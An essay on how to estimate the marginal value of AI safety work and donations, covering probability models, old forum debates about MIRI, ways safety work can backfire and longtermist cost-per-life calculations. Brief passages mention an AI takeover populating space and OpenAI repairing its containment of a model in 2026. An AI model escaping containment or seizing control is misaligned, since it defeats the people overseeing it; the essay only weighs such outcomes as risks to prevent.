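If success means that people avoid an AI catastrophe, two people can both seem nearly certain of doom and still differ enormously on the chance of success. Someone whose probability of doom, or P(doom), is 95% gives humanity a chance five million times as large as someone whose P(doom) is 99.999999%. A baseline chance of success of one in a million corresponds to a P(doom) of 99.9999%, and one in ten thousand corresponds to 99.99%.

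Very few people claim that the chance of success is as low as one in a million. Yampolskiy's highest estimate of the chance of catastrophe is above 99.9999%, though he has also given figures as low as 99.9%, which leaves a one in a thousand chance of success. Yudkowsky's estimate of "above 95%" is compatible with one in a million but doesn't imply it. The median AI researcher in AI Impacts' survey put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 90%. To defend 99.9999%, a pessimist would need to be almost sure that alignment won't turn out to be easier than it looks, that nobody will stop the dangerous projects, and that no argument for optimism is right.

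People who give safe general AI one chance in a million must expect doom, unless they think general AI will never exist. Others may get such a low figure because they list many required steps and multiply the probabilities as if the steps were independent. Twenty steps at 50% each come to just under one in a million.

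## How much difference one person or project can make

The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses a story to illustrate the difference between the chance of a disaster and the chance that one person can prevent it. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You object that this sounds like Pascal's mugging. He replies that it can't be, because the disaster he is offering to prevent has a 50% chance of happening.

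Few people would hand over the wallet. If there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger can do what he promises, paying him raises the chance of heaven by half that amount, because the coin might have landed heads anyway. The 50% hardly affects the decision. Similarly, a high P(doom) doesn't show that a donation to AI safety will help.

Thornley does think that AI safety work has a large enough chance of making a difference, because the outcome is unsettled and you are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. The point about acquaintances is rather weak on its own, since knowing someone who knows a president doesn't give you much influence over the president. If each of four people in a chain has a 10% chance of persuading the next, the message reaches the president one time in 10,000. If each has a 1% chance, it gets there one time in 100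 million, and the president must still act on it in a useful way. But people can try many chains, and one reader of Thornley's post reported that politicians and their staff are fairly easy to reach.

Another reader pointed out that small contributions add up. If 10,000 people each add one in 100,000 to the chance of success, together they add 10 percentage points, which a society would lose if it rejected each contribution as too small. A third reader thought that people who cite a high P(doom) are often talking about what governments should do. That makes their reply more reasonable, since governments acting together could probably reduce the danger a lot, but an individual still needs to estimate how much she would add to the chance of success.

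### Two models of the marginal chance

One way to get an estimate is to assume that effort multiplies the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Let x be the logarithm of the odds. The chance of success is then:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Mathematicians call this the logistic curve. Its slope is p × (1 − p), so a little extra effort adds most when success and failure are equally likely and adds almost nothing when either is nearly certain. Doubling the odds has these effects:

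| Chance before | Chance after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 2 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million | about 1 in a million |

Suppose that a thousand equally useful people together double the odds of success. If the chance was 50% before they started, each person adds about one in 6,000 to the chance of success. If it was one in 10,000, each adds about one in ten million. Each person's work therefore looks nearly worthless under extreme pessimism about the world, but not under moderate pessimism. A small project adds less than three times as much at 50% as at 10%, so people whose estimates differ within that range can largely agree about whether to fund it.

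The model assumes that a given amount of effort always multiplies the odds by the same factor, which may be false. If only a complete solution is useful, all of the improvement in the odds may come from the last tenth of the work.

It can also mislead someone whose 50% is an average. Imagine a researcher who gives even chances to two possibilities: alignment is so easy that the world has a 99.9% chance of success, or so hard that it has a 0.1% chance. Her overall estimate is 50%, so the table suggests that a project that doubles the odds of success would add almost 17 points. But it would add only 0.05 points in the easy case and 0.1 in the hard one, an average of about 0.075. Her project is worth less than a two-hundredth of what the table suggests, because success is almost certain without it in the easy case and very unlikely even with it in the hard one. She should apply the logistic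 model to each possibility separately and then average the results.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, proposed a model for problems whose difficulty nobody knows. It supposes that there is some total effort that would solve the problem, and that this total is equally likely to lie in any order of magnitude within a wide range. The gain from a project is then:

added chance = log₁₀(total with the project ÷ total without it) ÷ number of orders of magnitude

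Suppose solving alignment costs somewhere between $1 million and $100 trillion, with each of the eight orders of magnitude equally likely, and other people are going to spend $100 million. A donor who adds $1 million would raise the chance of a solution by log₁₀(1.01) ÷ 8, or about 0.05 percentage points (roughly one in 1,850). That is far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. If other people were going to spend $1 billion, the same donation would raise the chance by only about a tenth as much.

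Now suppose the field has already spent its $100 million and failed. That rules out the two cheapest orders of magnitude, leaving six, and the donor's million adds about 0.07%. In this model, failure so far makes the next million slightly more promising, because it shows only that the problem isn't cheap to solve.

The model assumes that a solution exists within the range, that money will buy it no matter who does the spending or when, and that developers will use the result before it is too late. If the chance that all of this holds is only one in a thousand, the donor's 0.05% falls to about one in two million. The even spread also reflects ignorance about how hard alignment is, so anyone who learns more about that should replace it.

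Someone who gives the world a one-in-a-million chance therefore can't also believe that a single donation adds 0.05%, or about one in 1,850, to that chance. She has to either accept Cotton-Barratt's model and give up her estimate, or say which of the model's assumptions is almost certainly false.

### One in a billion

In *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), the blogger multifoliaterose criticised Yudkowsky's apparent view of his own importance, arguing that nobody can have good reason to think himself the most important person in history before he has visibly changed the fate of humanity. In the comments, multifoliaterose gave Yudkowsky less than a one-in-a-billion chance of playing a critical role in the Friendly AI project he was working on.

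This estimate was odd from someone who had just accused another person of overconfidence. A one-in-a-billion chance is equivalent to nine independent things all happening when each has a one-in-ten chance, and multifoliaterose hadn't named any of them. Another reader of *The Importance of Self-Doubt* said the figure amounted to offering Yudkowsky a bet at a billion to one, and advised Yudkowsky to take it.

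One commenter estimated the figure from its parts, guessing at a 10% chance that general AI was easy enough to build in the next few decades, a 1% chance that in that case a team of supergeniuses could build the friendly kind first, and a 10% chance that Yudkowsky would assemble such a team. The commenter thought these guesses were conservative, and multiplied together they give one in 10,000. Even someone who is 90% sure that one in a billion is right, and gives the other 10% to this estimate, ends up at about one in 100,000.

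A second commenter calculated how many people would have to be as well qualified as Yudkowsky for his chance to be one in a billion. The commenter assumed at least a 1% chance that somebody builds general AI fairly soon, with about ten people in critical roles, drawn at random from everyone qualified. Under those assumptions, the answer is 100 million people. The commenter counted only 3.3 million workers in all computing and mathematical occupations, and guessed that one in a hundred of them had heard of Friendly AI. That leaves 33,000 candidates, which makes the chance about one in 330,000.

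Multifoliaterose gave two answers. The first is that mathematicians' output varies by several orders of magnitude, so treating someone as a random draw from everyone qualified may greatly overstate their chances if they aren't near the top. The second is that the calculation assumes friendly AI will come before unfriendly AI. The second answer is better, because a person could play a critical role in building AI without playing one in making it safe. But neither answer comes close to explaining a factor of 3,000 without numbers, and multifoliaterose gave none.

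Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, asked whether one in a billion meant that the world needed a billion researchers of Yudkowsky's level. If one person in 10,000 has that much ability, the world would need more than a thousand times its population to supply them. One reply gave the example of a man who has very little chance of getting his couch down the stairs alone but can probably manage it with a friend. Similarly, 100,000 researchers may be able to do something that each of them has much less than one chance in 100,000 of doing alone. The logistic model leaves this out. When people need one another, a person's chance of succeeding alone is weak evidence of what he adds to a group.

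Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach, arguing that whether some piece of mathematics is critical to Friendly AI depends on the mathematics, and that nobody can find that out by asking which beliefs would make a person look deluded. He added that if almost no one else was working on the problem, that was the world's fault. A commenter replied that most people who think themselves uniquely important are wrong, which is evidence against any particular one of them. Both points seem right. The record of such people should lower anyone's starting estimate of Yudkowsky's importance, but evidence about the problem itself could raise it again.

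In October 2010 multifoliaterose narrowed the claim. According to *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, it covered only an attempt by Yudkowsky and at most a dozen others to build a Friendly AI by themselves. It didn't cover his networking and advocacy, which multifoliaterose thought might do a lot of good. For much of the quarrel, then, the two sides had been arguing about different events. The narrow claim has held up quite well, given MIRI's later turn towards policy and the size of the companies that build the most capable systems. But a donor in 2010 was also paying for the advocacy, so she couldn't judge what her money would do from an estimate that left it out.

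### Startups and track records

Three years later the argument was about the institute. Peter Hurford asked in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* what that estimate was based on and what counted as success. The word "medium" mattered because Yudkowsky refused to justify the work by multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous value.

He answered that success would most obviously mean building a Friendly AI, though he would also count it as success if others took up MIRI's work after the institute was gone. His main reason for hope was that nobody else seemed to be doing the same thing. One more person hardly matters on a rope that many people are pulling, but "this is not a well-tugged rope". Cotton-Barratt's model supports this point. An extra million dollars would add 0.5% if everyone else were going to spend $10 million, ten times as much as if they were going to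 spend $100 million.

A commenter called Furcas was willing to believe in progress but not in success, since getting 80% of the way is worthless "if we all die first". Asked how likely it was that MIRI would have been valuable if the future did turn out well, Furcas said more than 10% and maybe 50%. If "valuable" means that success depended on MIRI, the two opinions combine easily:

marginal chance = chance of success × share of successes that depended on the project

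With a 1% chance of success and a 50% share, MIRI would add half a percentage point. (This ignores the cases in which a project prevents a success that would otherwise have happened.)

Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, thought Furcas had underestimated the world's chance of success and overestimated how much difference MIRI would make. He argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve the problem in under 50 years, then a few hundred AI systems not much smarter than people, running 1,200 times as fast, could solve it in less than a month. In that case, somebody else would probably solve it without MIRI. Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that such systems would be good at the philosophical questions on which he thought safety depends. He thought they might speed up the dangerous research more than the safety research.

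Shulman nonetheless considered MIRI worth having. He pointed out that most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine won't invent one, and most political activists won't swing an election. He thought 10% was far too high an estimate of MIRI's chance of averting the danger, but a project against a danger this large doesn't need a 10% chance to deserve money.

Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to estimate chances of this kind. He knew of no fair rule by which someone could dismiss MIRI without also dismissing Apple and Google before they succeeded, or his own smaller "impossibilities". For example, he had set out to write the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction in the world and use it to recruit medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A sceptic who looked only at the usual results of writing fan fiction would have advised him against it.

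Shulman replied that such statistics are neither mysterious nor hopeless. One can start with how often startups succeed, then adjust for the founders' experience, their past results and the judgement of leading investors. This method would have given the young Apple a moderate chance of doing well and between a one in 100 and a one in 1,000 chance of enormous success. Google's founders committed themselves heavily only once they had an algorithm with obvious commercial value. One participant had known Mark Zuckerberg at college and had already rated him the most promising entrepreneur around, based on his intelligence, ambition and past projects, so ordinary evidence can at least sometimes pick out exceptional people.

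On Apple and Google, Shulman has the better argument. If a thousand startups look equally good and one becomes a giant, a forecaster who gave each of them a 0.1% chance was right, even though her forecast for the giant will seem absurdly pessimistic. A fair test has to include the failures. Shulman applied this to Yudkowsky's record as well. The fan fiction succeeded, but it was one of several attempts at the same goal, and most of the others had wasted time. Earlier failures included a programming language and commercial software. Yudkowsky also mentioned a startup that he had expected to fail. An acquaintance who believed in its founder had predicted that it would do well, and by 2013 it was doing well. Shulman remembered the acquaintance saying similar things about several other people, most of whom had done less well.

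He had another reason for doubt. Giving MIRI a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen requires believing that alignment is hard enough to defeat the rest of the field but easy enough for a small team, that ordinary AI researchers and governments will cope badly, and that MIRI is extraordinarily productive. Yudkowsky's opinion on each of these made his own work seem more important. His opinions might all be correct, but other people who considered the same questions tended to reach a mix of answers.

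Yudkowsky asked Shulman for the smallest achievement that would make him give up his method. Shulman suggested having independent AI experts judge the output of MIRI's workshops without knowing who had produced it. If they found it many times more productive than the work of comparable researchers, his model would be badly wrong. Yudkowsky thought academics would be poor judges of such work and didn't expect to pass the test before the end of the world. He may have been right about the academics, but he offered donors no other test. He thought donors didn't need a probability and could compare MIRI with the other ways of getting a good outcome. That comparison is enough for donors who have already decided to spend their money on reducing the danger from AI, but it doesn't help those who might spend it on malaria.

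### When the difference is negative

All of these estimates assume that safety work helps or, at worst, does nothing. Wei Dai questioned this in the 2013 discussion. MIRI was studying decision theory and logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows), and progress on either could help people build any kind of AI, including unsafe AI. If so, even a donor willing to act on a small chance of success has to count that harm before concluding that the work is worthwhile.

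Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that the work did more harm than good on average. He argued that good deeds often achieve nothing but seldom backfire completely, and that researchers can keep dangerous results private. Wei Dai answered that people who build AI never believe their own work does more harm than good, so Yudkowsky's confidence was poor evidence. He also expected secrets to leak, because stealing information is much easier than protecting it. He preferred warning people and doing research that wouldn't bring AI closer, such as research on ethics. Another participant thought it unfair to compare someone who works on making AI benevolent with people who expect it to be benevolent without such work. That is a fair point about motives, but anyone can use a theorem once it is public.

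The effect of speeding up AI depends on what people would do with extra time. Suppose that each year of delay raises the chance of success by one percentage point because researchers use it well. A project that brings general AI forward by a week then lowers that chance by about 0.02 points. The million-dollar donation in Cotton-Barratt's model added 0.05 points, so it would still help overall if it also sped AI up by a week. Speeding AI up by a month would lower the chance by 0.08 points, which is more than the donation added.

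Safety work that succeeds only for a while could also do harm, by making the eventual failure worse. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would climb higher and the fall would kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

Their argument against AI safety measures has the same four premises. First, an AI system will certainly fail at some point, where a failure means an event that kills at least 10,000 people. Second, the more powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse the expected result. Third, safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. Fourth, nobody should do something they expect to make things worse. The argument doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments, because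 clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. The three philosophers present it as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but hardly anyone will accept the conclusion, and they challenge the reader to find the faulty premise.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply and think all of them face serious problems. An optimist denies that failure is certain. Someone who favours mitigation accepts that AI will fail and tries to limit the damage, as one might by putting a net under a climber. A holist looks beyond the first failure, because people might learn from it or because the benefits of AI might outweigh it.

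They argue against the optimist that making accidents rarer isn't enough, because AI will be more powerful by the time the next one happens. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. But every safety measure relies on people and equipment that sometimes fail, and near-perfect safety takes much finer control than causing damage does. They compare this to darts, where hitting a bullseye that fills a tenth of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target. AI could also improve safety, but even if it helped exactly as much as it added to the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and a single moment when the danger outweighed the safety would be enough for a disaster.

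These are good reasons to expect some failure eventually, but weaker reasons to withhold the chalk, because that decision depends on how likely the climber is to fall once she has it. Say that a low fall does 1 unit of harm and a high fall does 10. Without chalk she certainly has the low fall. With chalk she either has the high fall or reaches the top. If reaching the top is worth nothing in itself, the chalk is a good idea whenever her chance of falling is below 10%. If reaching the top is worth 5 units, the threshold rises to 40%. The argument for withholding the chalk is therefore strongest for somebody who is nearly sure of doom, and that person should be wary of any safety measure whose main effect is to let developers carry on.

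OpenAI kept developing AI after repairing its containment in the autumn of 2026. Those repairs reduced the danger if they will also hold for the next, stronger model, but otherwise they only helped OpenAI continue towards a model it can't contain. A safety project that persuades people to stop building stronger models, or to wait until there are adequate safeguards, avoids the objection that safety work can increase the danger by helping developers continue.

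False confidence can do harm in a similar way. Suppose a developer has a new system with a 20% chance of being dangerous. Without a test, the developer is nervous and releases such a system only half the time, so the chance of disaster is 10%. Then a safety team provides a test, and the developer releases every system that passes and none that fail. If the test catches 60% of dangerous systems and never flags a safe one, the chance of disaster falls to 8%. If it catches only 40%, the chance rises to 12%, so the test makes things worse even though it detects some dangerous systems. The safety team can avoid this by making sure the developer understands how many dangerous systems the test misses.

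To allow for all this, a donor needs to estimate two chances and subtract:

marginal chance = chance of turning failure into success − chance of turning success into failure

If a project has a three in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and a one in 10,000 chance of causing one, it lowers the net risk by two in 10,000. If its chance of causing one is instead four in 10,000, it raises the net risk, and a donor should not fund it. One of Thornley's readers observed that most people who work on AI safety think some respected projects are making things worse, but they disagree about which ones.

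The donor will usually be unsure how much harm the project could do, so she should use the average of her estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she is 75% confident that the project has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but thinks there is a 25% chance that the true figure is nine in 10,000. The average is three in 10,000, which equals the benefit, so the project's expected effect on the chance of success is zero even though it probably does more good than harm.

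## Multiplying a small chance by a large value

A donor who has estimated a project's net marginal chance still has to work out what that chance is worth. If success means preventing a catastrophe that would kill everybody, she can start by counting the people it would save:

cost per life = cost of the project ÷ (marginal chance × number of people saved)

### Counting only the people alive today

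Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the deaths of all 8 billion people now alive. It saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it saves 800,000 lives at $1,250 each.

Donors can also save lives in more ordinary ways. *Our Top Charities*, last updated by the charity evaluator GiveWell in September 2025, estimates that saving a life costs about $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medicine, $4,500 with cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 with mosquito nets. At a chance of one in a million, the AI programme costs at least 20 times as much per life as any of these. At one in ten thousand, it costs only a quarter to a third as much. The break-even chance is between one in 28,000 and one in 44,000. People use "one in ten thousand" and "one in a million" almost interchangeably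 to mean "practically no chance", but only the first justifies the donation here.

The comparison makes the AI programme look slightly better than it is, because the charities mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. If a saved child gains 60 years and the average person alive gains 40, the $1,250 is equivalent to about $1,900, which is still cheaper than vitamin A.

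Governments routinely pay far more to save a life than GiveWell's charities do. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) notes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. If each person saved gains 40 years, $125,000 a life is about $3,100 per year of life, so a world government could reasonably fund even the one-in-a-million programme. A country of 340 million that counted only its own citizens would pay about $74,000 per year of life, which is probably near the limit. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues on similar grounds that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. It considers this a better basis for policy than the value of the distant future, which would justify extreme sacrifices that democratic governments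 could not impose on people alive today.

*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point saves present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities if it costs less than $234 billion. With 8 billion people and GiveWell's current figures, the limit is between $280 billion and $440 billion. But the post also points out that if only present people count, preventing extinction competes with preventing disasters that would kill billions of people but probably not end humanity. It assumes a 40% chance of nuclear war within a century, 5 billion deaths if it happens, and a cost of $25 billion to remove a hundredth of the risk. On these assumptions, preventing nuclear war costs $1,250 per life saved, the same as the AI programme at one in ten thousand.

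### Three early estimates

The best-known early attempt at this calculation is from Anna Salamon's talk at the Singularity Institute's 2009 summit. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that she started from a 7% risk from AI and about 7 billion affected lives. In the comments on a Singularity Institute fundraising appeal (2011), a reader quoted her result from the transcript, that $100 of funding would save "something like 800 lives", which works out to 12.5 cents per life. Another reader replied that a rough calculation with that kind of result is probably wrong.

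Salamon's inputs, a 7% chance of 7 billion deaths, give 490 million expected deaths. If every dollar prevented eight of them, about $61 million would remove the whole danger. By 2020 one foundation, Open Philanthropy, was spending a large part of that sum on AI safety and policy each year, and the danger remains. The figure could be right only for the first dollars, before the easiest work was done. Salamon had warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much, although she also called the bargain robust. She later withdrew that claim and lowered her estimate of what a donation achieves, but still considered it high.

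*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* reached a similar result with a model in which one AI researcher, picked at random, decides the fate of humanity, and donors can pay to persuade researchers to take safety seriously. It estimated that each dollar lowers the risk by three in a billion, saving a little over two of the 7 billion people then alive. The correct product is 21. The post described even its lower figure as suspiciously large.

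Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, gave more modest numbers as an example of what someone in the field might believe. The example assumes a 10% chance that people create superintelligence within 100 years, and a 30% chance that harder and earlier work can solve the safety problem. It also assumes that five suitable people who spend their careers on the problem add 0.3 percentage points to the chance of solving it, a hundredth of that 30%. Together they have a 0.03% chance of making the difference, and each person's share is 0.006%, or about one in 17,000.

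Wiblin doesn't multiply the chance of success by a value. Like Shulman, he compares the work to politics and malaria research, to argue that the case for it needn't rely on an enormous payoff. To include a value, suppose the five careers cost $20 million in total and success saves 8 billion people. They would then save 2.4 million lives in expectation, at about $8 each.

That seems too good to be true, and two of the inputs are probably too optimistic. Wiblin was estimating the chance of making an AI significantly more aligned, which might prevent extinction only occasionally. If it does so one time in 100, the cost rises to $833 per life. He also based the team's contribution on five people increasing the total effort by 20%, which implies a field of only about 25 people. If the field is now 100 times as large and each person's contribution is proportionally smaller, the cost rises by another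 factor of 100, to about $83,000 per life, which is a poor bargain.

### Adding the people who might live later

Extinction would also prevent everybody who might otherwise have lived from existing. Bostrom's calculation of what this is worth, which Thorstad reconstructs, starts from a scenario that Bostrom considers conservative. Humanity never leaves Earth, and a billion people live here at any one time for another billion years. If each lives for 100 years, the number of future lives is:

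1 billion people × 1 billion years ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶ lives

That is ten million billion. A millionth of one percentage point is a chance of one in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸, so lowering the risk by that amount is worth:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives

By the same calculation, the $1 billion programme with a one-in-a-million chance of success saves an expected 10 billion lives, at ten cents each. The cost was $125,000 per life when the calculation included only people alive today.

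Bostrom's larger figures assume that people settle other star systems and that computers run conscious minds. He estimated that such a civilisation could produce at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of 100 years each. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give 10³⁰, so he understated the result by a factor of ten billion, but the error does not affect his argument.

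In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to be more careful. Their main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10²⁴, but they repeat every calculation with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure assumes 10 billion lives a century for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with no space settlement and no digital minds. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper instead reaches 10¹⁴ by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years at 10 billion lives a century.

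The expected number of future people is so large because the average depends almost entirely on the largest future that a person doesn't rule out. A 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number, but a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years multiplies the lowest estimate by about 100.

For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the next century, well below most of the estimates they cite. They also assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of these catastrophes. The marginal chance is therefore:

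0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or one in 100,000

Each $100 spent on AI safety buys a one-in-a-trillion chance, which is worth a trillion lives on their main estimate, a million on the middle one and 100 on the lowest. They put the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets at $4,000, so $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives. Even on the lowest estimate, spending the money on AI safety does 4,000 times as much good.

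But if only the 8 billion people alive today count, their figures imply a cost of $12,500 per life saved, which is worse than any of GiveWell's top charities. With these cautious inputs, the case therefore depends on counting future people. It doesn't if the risk is 10%, the median estimate among researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, because the cost then falls to $125 per life with their other assumption unchanged.

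An AI takeover also might not leave the universe empty. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI in control of civilisation might settle the stars and create an enormous workforce of other AI systems, which could be conscious. The loss would then depend on how good their lives were compared with the lives people would have created. If the AI's civilisation were half as good as the one people would have created, preventing the takeover would be worth half as much as preventing an empty future. If its workers were miserable, preventing the takeover would be worth more than preventing an empty future.

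### If later risks remain high

All these calculations assume that humanity will have a long future if it survives AI. Thorstad argues that this assumption is mistaken, because even if AI doesn't destroy us in this century, something else may do so in the next. Preventing the first disaster would then gain us only the time until the second.

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he uses a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same risk r of extinction. The expected number of completed centuries is:

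(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk of disaster is 10% a century, humanity can expect to survive 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine, centuries before the one in which the disaster happens. Including that century, the total is ten.

Suppose we remove this century's 10% risk entirely but leave the later risks unchanged. Humanity is then certain to complete this century and can expect nine more, so the expected number of completed centuries rises from nine to ten. The most that existential safety work could achieve this century is therefore worth one extra century. In Bostrom's scenario, where a century contains a billion lives, surviving this century is worth ten billion lives instead of 10¹⁶. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point then saves 100 lives instead of 100 million.

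For the $1 billion programme, assume 10 billion lives a century. The cost per life depends on the later risk as follows:

| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries | Cost per life at one in a million | Cost per life at one in ten thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | $20,000 | $200 |
| 10% | 10 | $10,000 | $100 |
| 1% | 100 | $1,000 | $10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $100 | $1 |

Counting future people still strengthens the case, but with a 10% risk it does so by a factor of about 12, not a million. The one-in-a-million programme is worse than GiveWell's charities unless the later risk is below about 4 or 5% a century.

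In this model, work on existential risk is worth less if the danger is permanently high, although people often cite high danger as the reason to do it. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth half the value of the present century if the usual risk is 2% per century, but only a twentieth if it is 20%. More optimistic assumptions about growth don't help the pessimist's case much. Even if the value of each century rises with the square of its number, so that the tenth is worth 100 times the first, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth less than five times the present century.

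Thorstad (2023) explains why Bostrom's reduction looked so small. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk must stay below about two in a million in each of ten million centuries, which a donor can't achieve by preventing one disaster.

### The reply that the danger will pass

The usual answer is that we live in a "time of perils", an idea Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, people have acquired the power to destroy themselves before learning to control it, but if they survive the next century or two, the risk will fall and stay low.

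If that is right, reducing risk could again be very valuable. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% when the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% a century. The cut is worth 160 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20%. The value is this large only if the danger passes quickly and the later risk is extremely low. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only three centuries, because people who survive this century have just a 1.4% chance of surviving the other 19. If the danger lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1% a century, the cut is worth less than two centuries.

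Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. People who hope that humanity will become wiser are vague about how this would happen. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but natural risks are a small part of the total. The philosopher Toby Ord puts all natural risks this century at one in ten thousand and the total risk at one in six. Thorstad thinks the best argument that the risk will fall is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the pessimists mainly fear new technology. It also assumes that societies spend their money optimally.

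Thorstad deliberately leaves out the reason that matters most here: AI itself might end the danger. A superintelligence that reliably acted for humanity's good could presumably detect engineered viruses and prevent wars, so building one would also lower later risks. This argument works if success means something like Friendly AI. If success means only that AI causes no catastrophe, people might remain just as exposed to other dangers.

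A donor doesn't need to be convinced that the danger will pass, either. Suppose she is 90% sure that the risk will stay at 10% a century, and gives a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.01% as soon as this century is over. She should expect:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,009 centuries

The one-in-a-million programme then costs about $100 per life. To bring the cost back to $4,500, Thorstad would have to persuade her that the chance of a safe future is below about one in 800, and his arguments are not nearly that strong. But nearly all the value now comes from a possibility she thinks unlikely, which adds a second small chance to her calculation.

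Even a safe future might contain few people. Thorstad cites a projection by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if women have 1.66 children each on average, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. If we count 30 billion future people plus the 8 billion alive today, the one-in-a-million programme costs about $26,000 per life. A projection over many centuries assumes that people never change their habits, and digital minds wouldn't reproduce as people do. But it at least estimates how many people there will be, unlike the 10¹⁶ figure, which is an estimate of how many there could be.

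### Whether possible people count

Deciding not to have a child isn't comparable to letting a child die. Some philosophers conclude from this that bringing happy people into existence isn't a benefit, though making existing people happy is. On that view, extinction is bad mainly because of what the people who die lose, so the $125,000 and $1,250 figures are roughly right.

Others give future people some weight, but less than full weight. If each future life counts for a thousandth of a present one, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives still count for more than a thousand times as much as the present population. But at a risk of 10% a century, only 100 billion lives remain, and the same weight makes them count for about 1% as much as the present population. Thorstad argues more generally that few moral objections can outweigh astronomical numbers on their own, but that they become much more powerful once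 the numbers are smaller.

Discounting by date has a larger effect. If a life counts for 1% less with each year of delay, 100 million births a year are equivalent to only about 10 billion lives today, even if humanity lasts forever. The one-in-a-million programme then costs about $56,000 per life, counting everyone. Economists have good reasons to discount money, because people can invest it, but it is harder to justify giving a person's suffering less weight because of when she is born. At a discount of 1% a year, one death today is worse than 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

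AI also complicates the view that creating people has no value. If an AI that took over would populate space with conscious workers anyway, preventing a takeover would change how well future beings live as well as how many there are. Someone who sees no benefit in creating happy people may still think it very important to avoid creating miserable ones.

### What a large payoff can hide

James Fodor, a critic of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, objects that the size of the payoff protects the rest of the argument from criticism. However many premises a critic shows to be improbable, a defender can reply that the stakes are large enough to make up for it. If an argument for AI safety work has five independent premises, each with a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is one in 100,000. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the expected value is 100 billion lives. If a critic then shows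 that each premise has only a 1% chance, the expected value is still a million lives, and the argument still concludes that the work is worth doing.

Fodor adds that anyone who imagines a terrible enough outcome can use the same defence. An environmentalist could say that humanity would never settle the galaxy if it ruined the Earth, and a political activist could say the same about adopting the wrong ideology. Anyone who makes this argument has to show that the expected value is large, and can't infer it from the size of the imagined outcome.

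One reader answered that these causes don't all have the same probability and that, since nobody can support all of them, it makes sense to compare them and choose the best, which may well be AI. Fodor replied that no one had shown that AI safety was the best choice. The reader is right to compare causes, but when two causes would both save the same future, only their marginal chances of saving it matter, because multiplying both chances by 10²⁴ doesn't change which is higher.

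The estimates by Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the difficulty. Using their lowest estimate of the number of future lives, $100 spent on detecting asteroids saves 0.00003 lives, compared with 0.02 for preventing pandemics, 100 for AI safety and 0.025 for mosquito nets. Only AI safety beats the nets, by a factor of thousands. They based the asteroid estimate on the cost and results of a NASA survey, but they say there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI safety, and their assumption that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes is their own judgement.

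## How far such small estimates can be trusted

Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth about once in a hundred million years, so the chance of such an impact in any given century is roughly one in a million. That estimate rests on a long record of impacts. Nobody has a similar record of worlds that built general AI, so a one-in-a-million estimate for safe general AI can't be checked against a known frequency.

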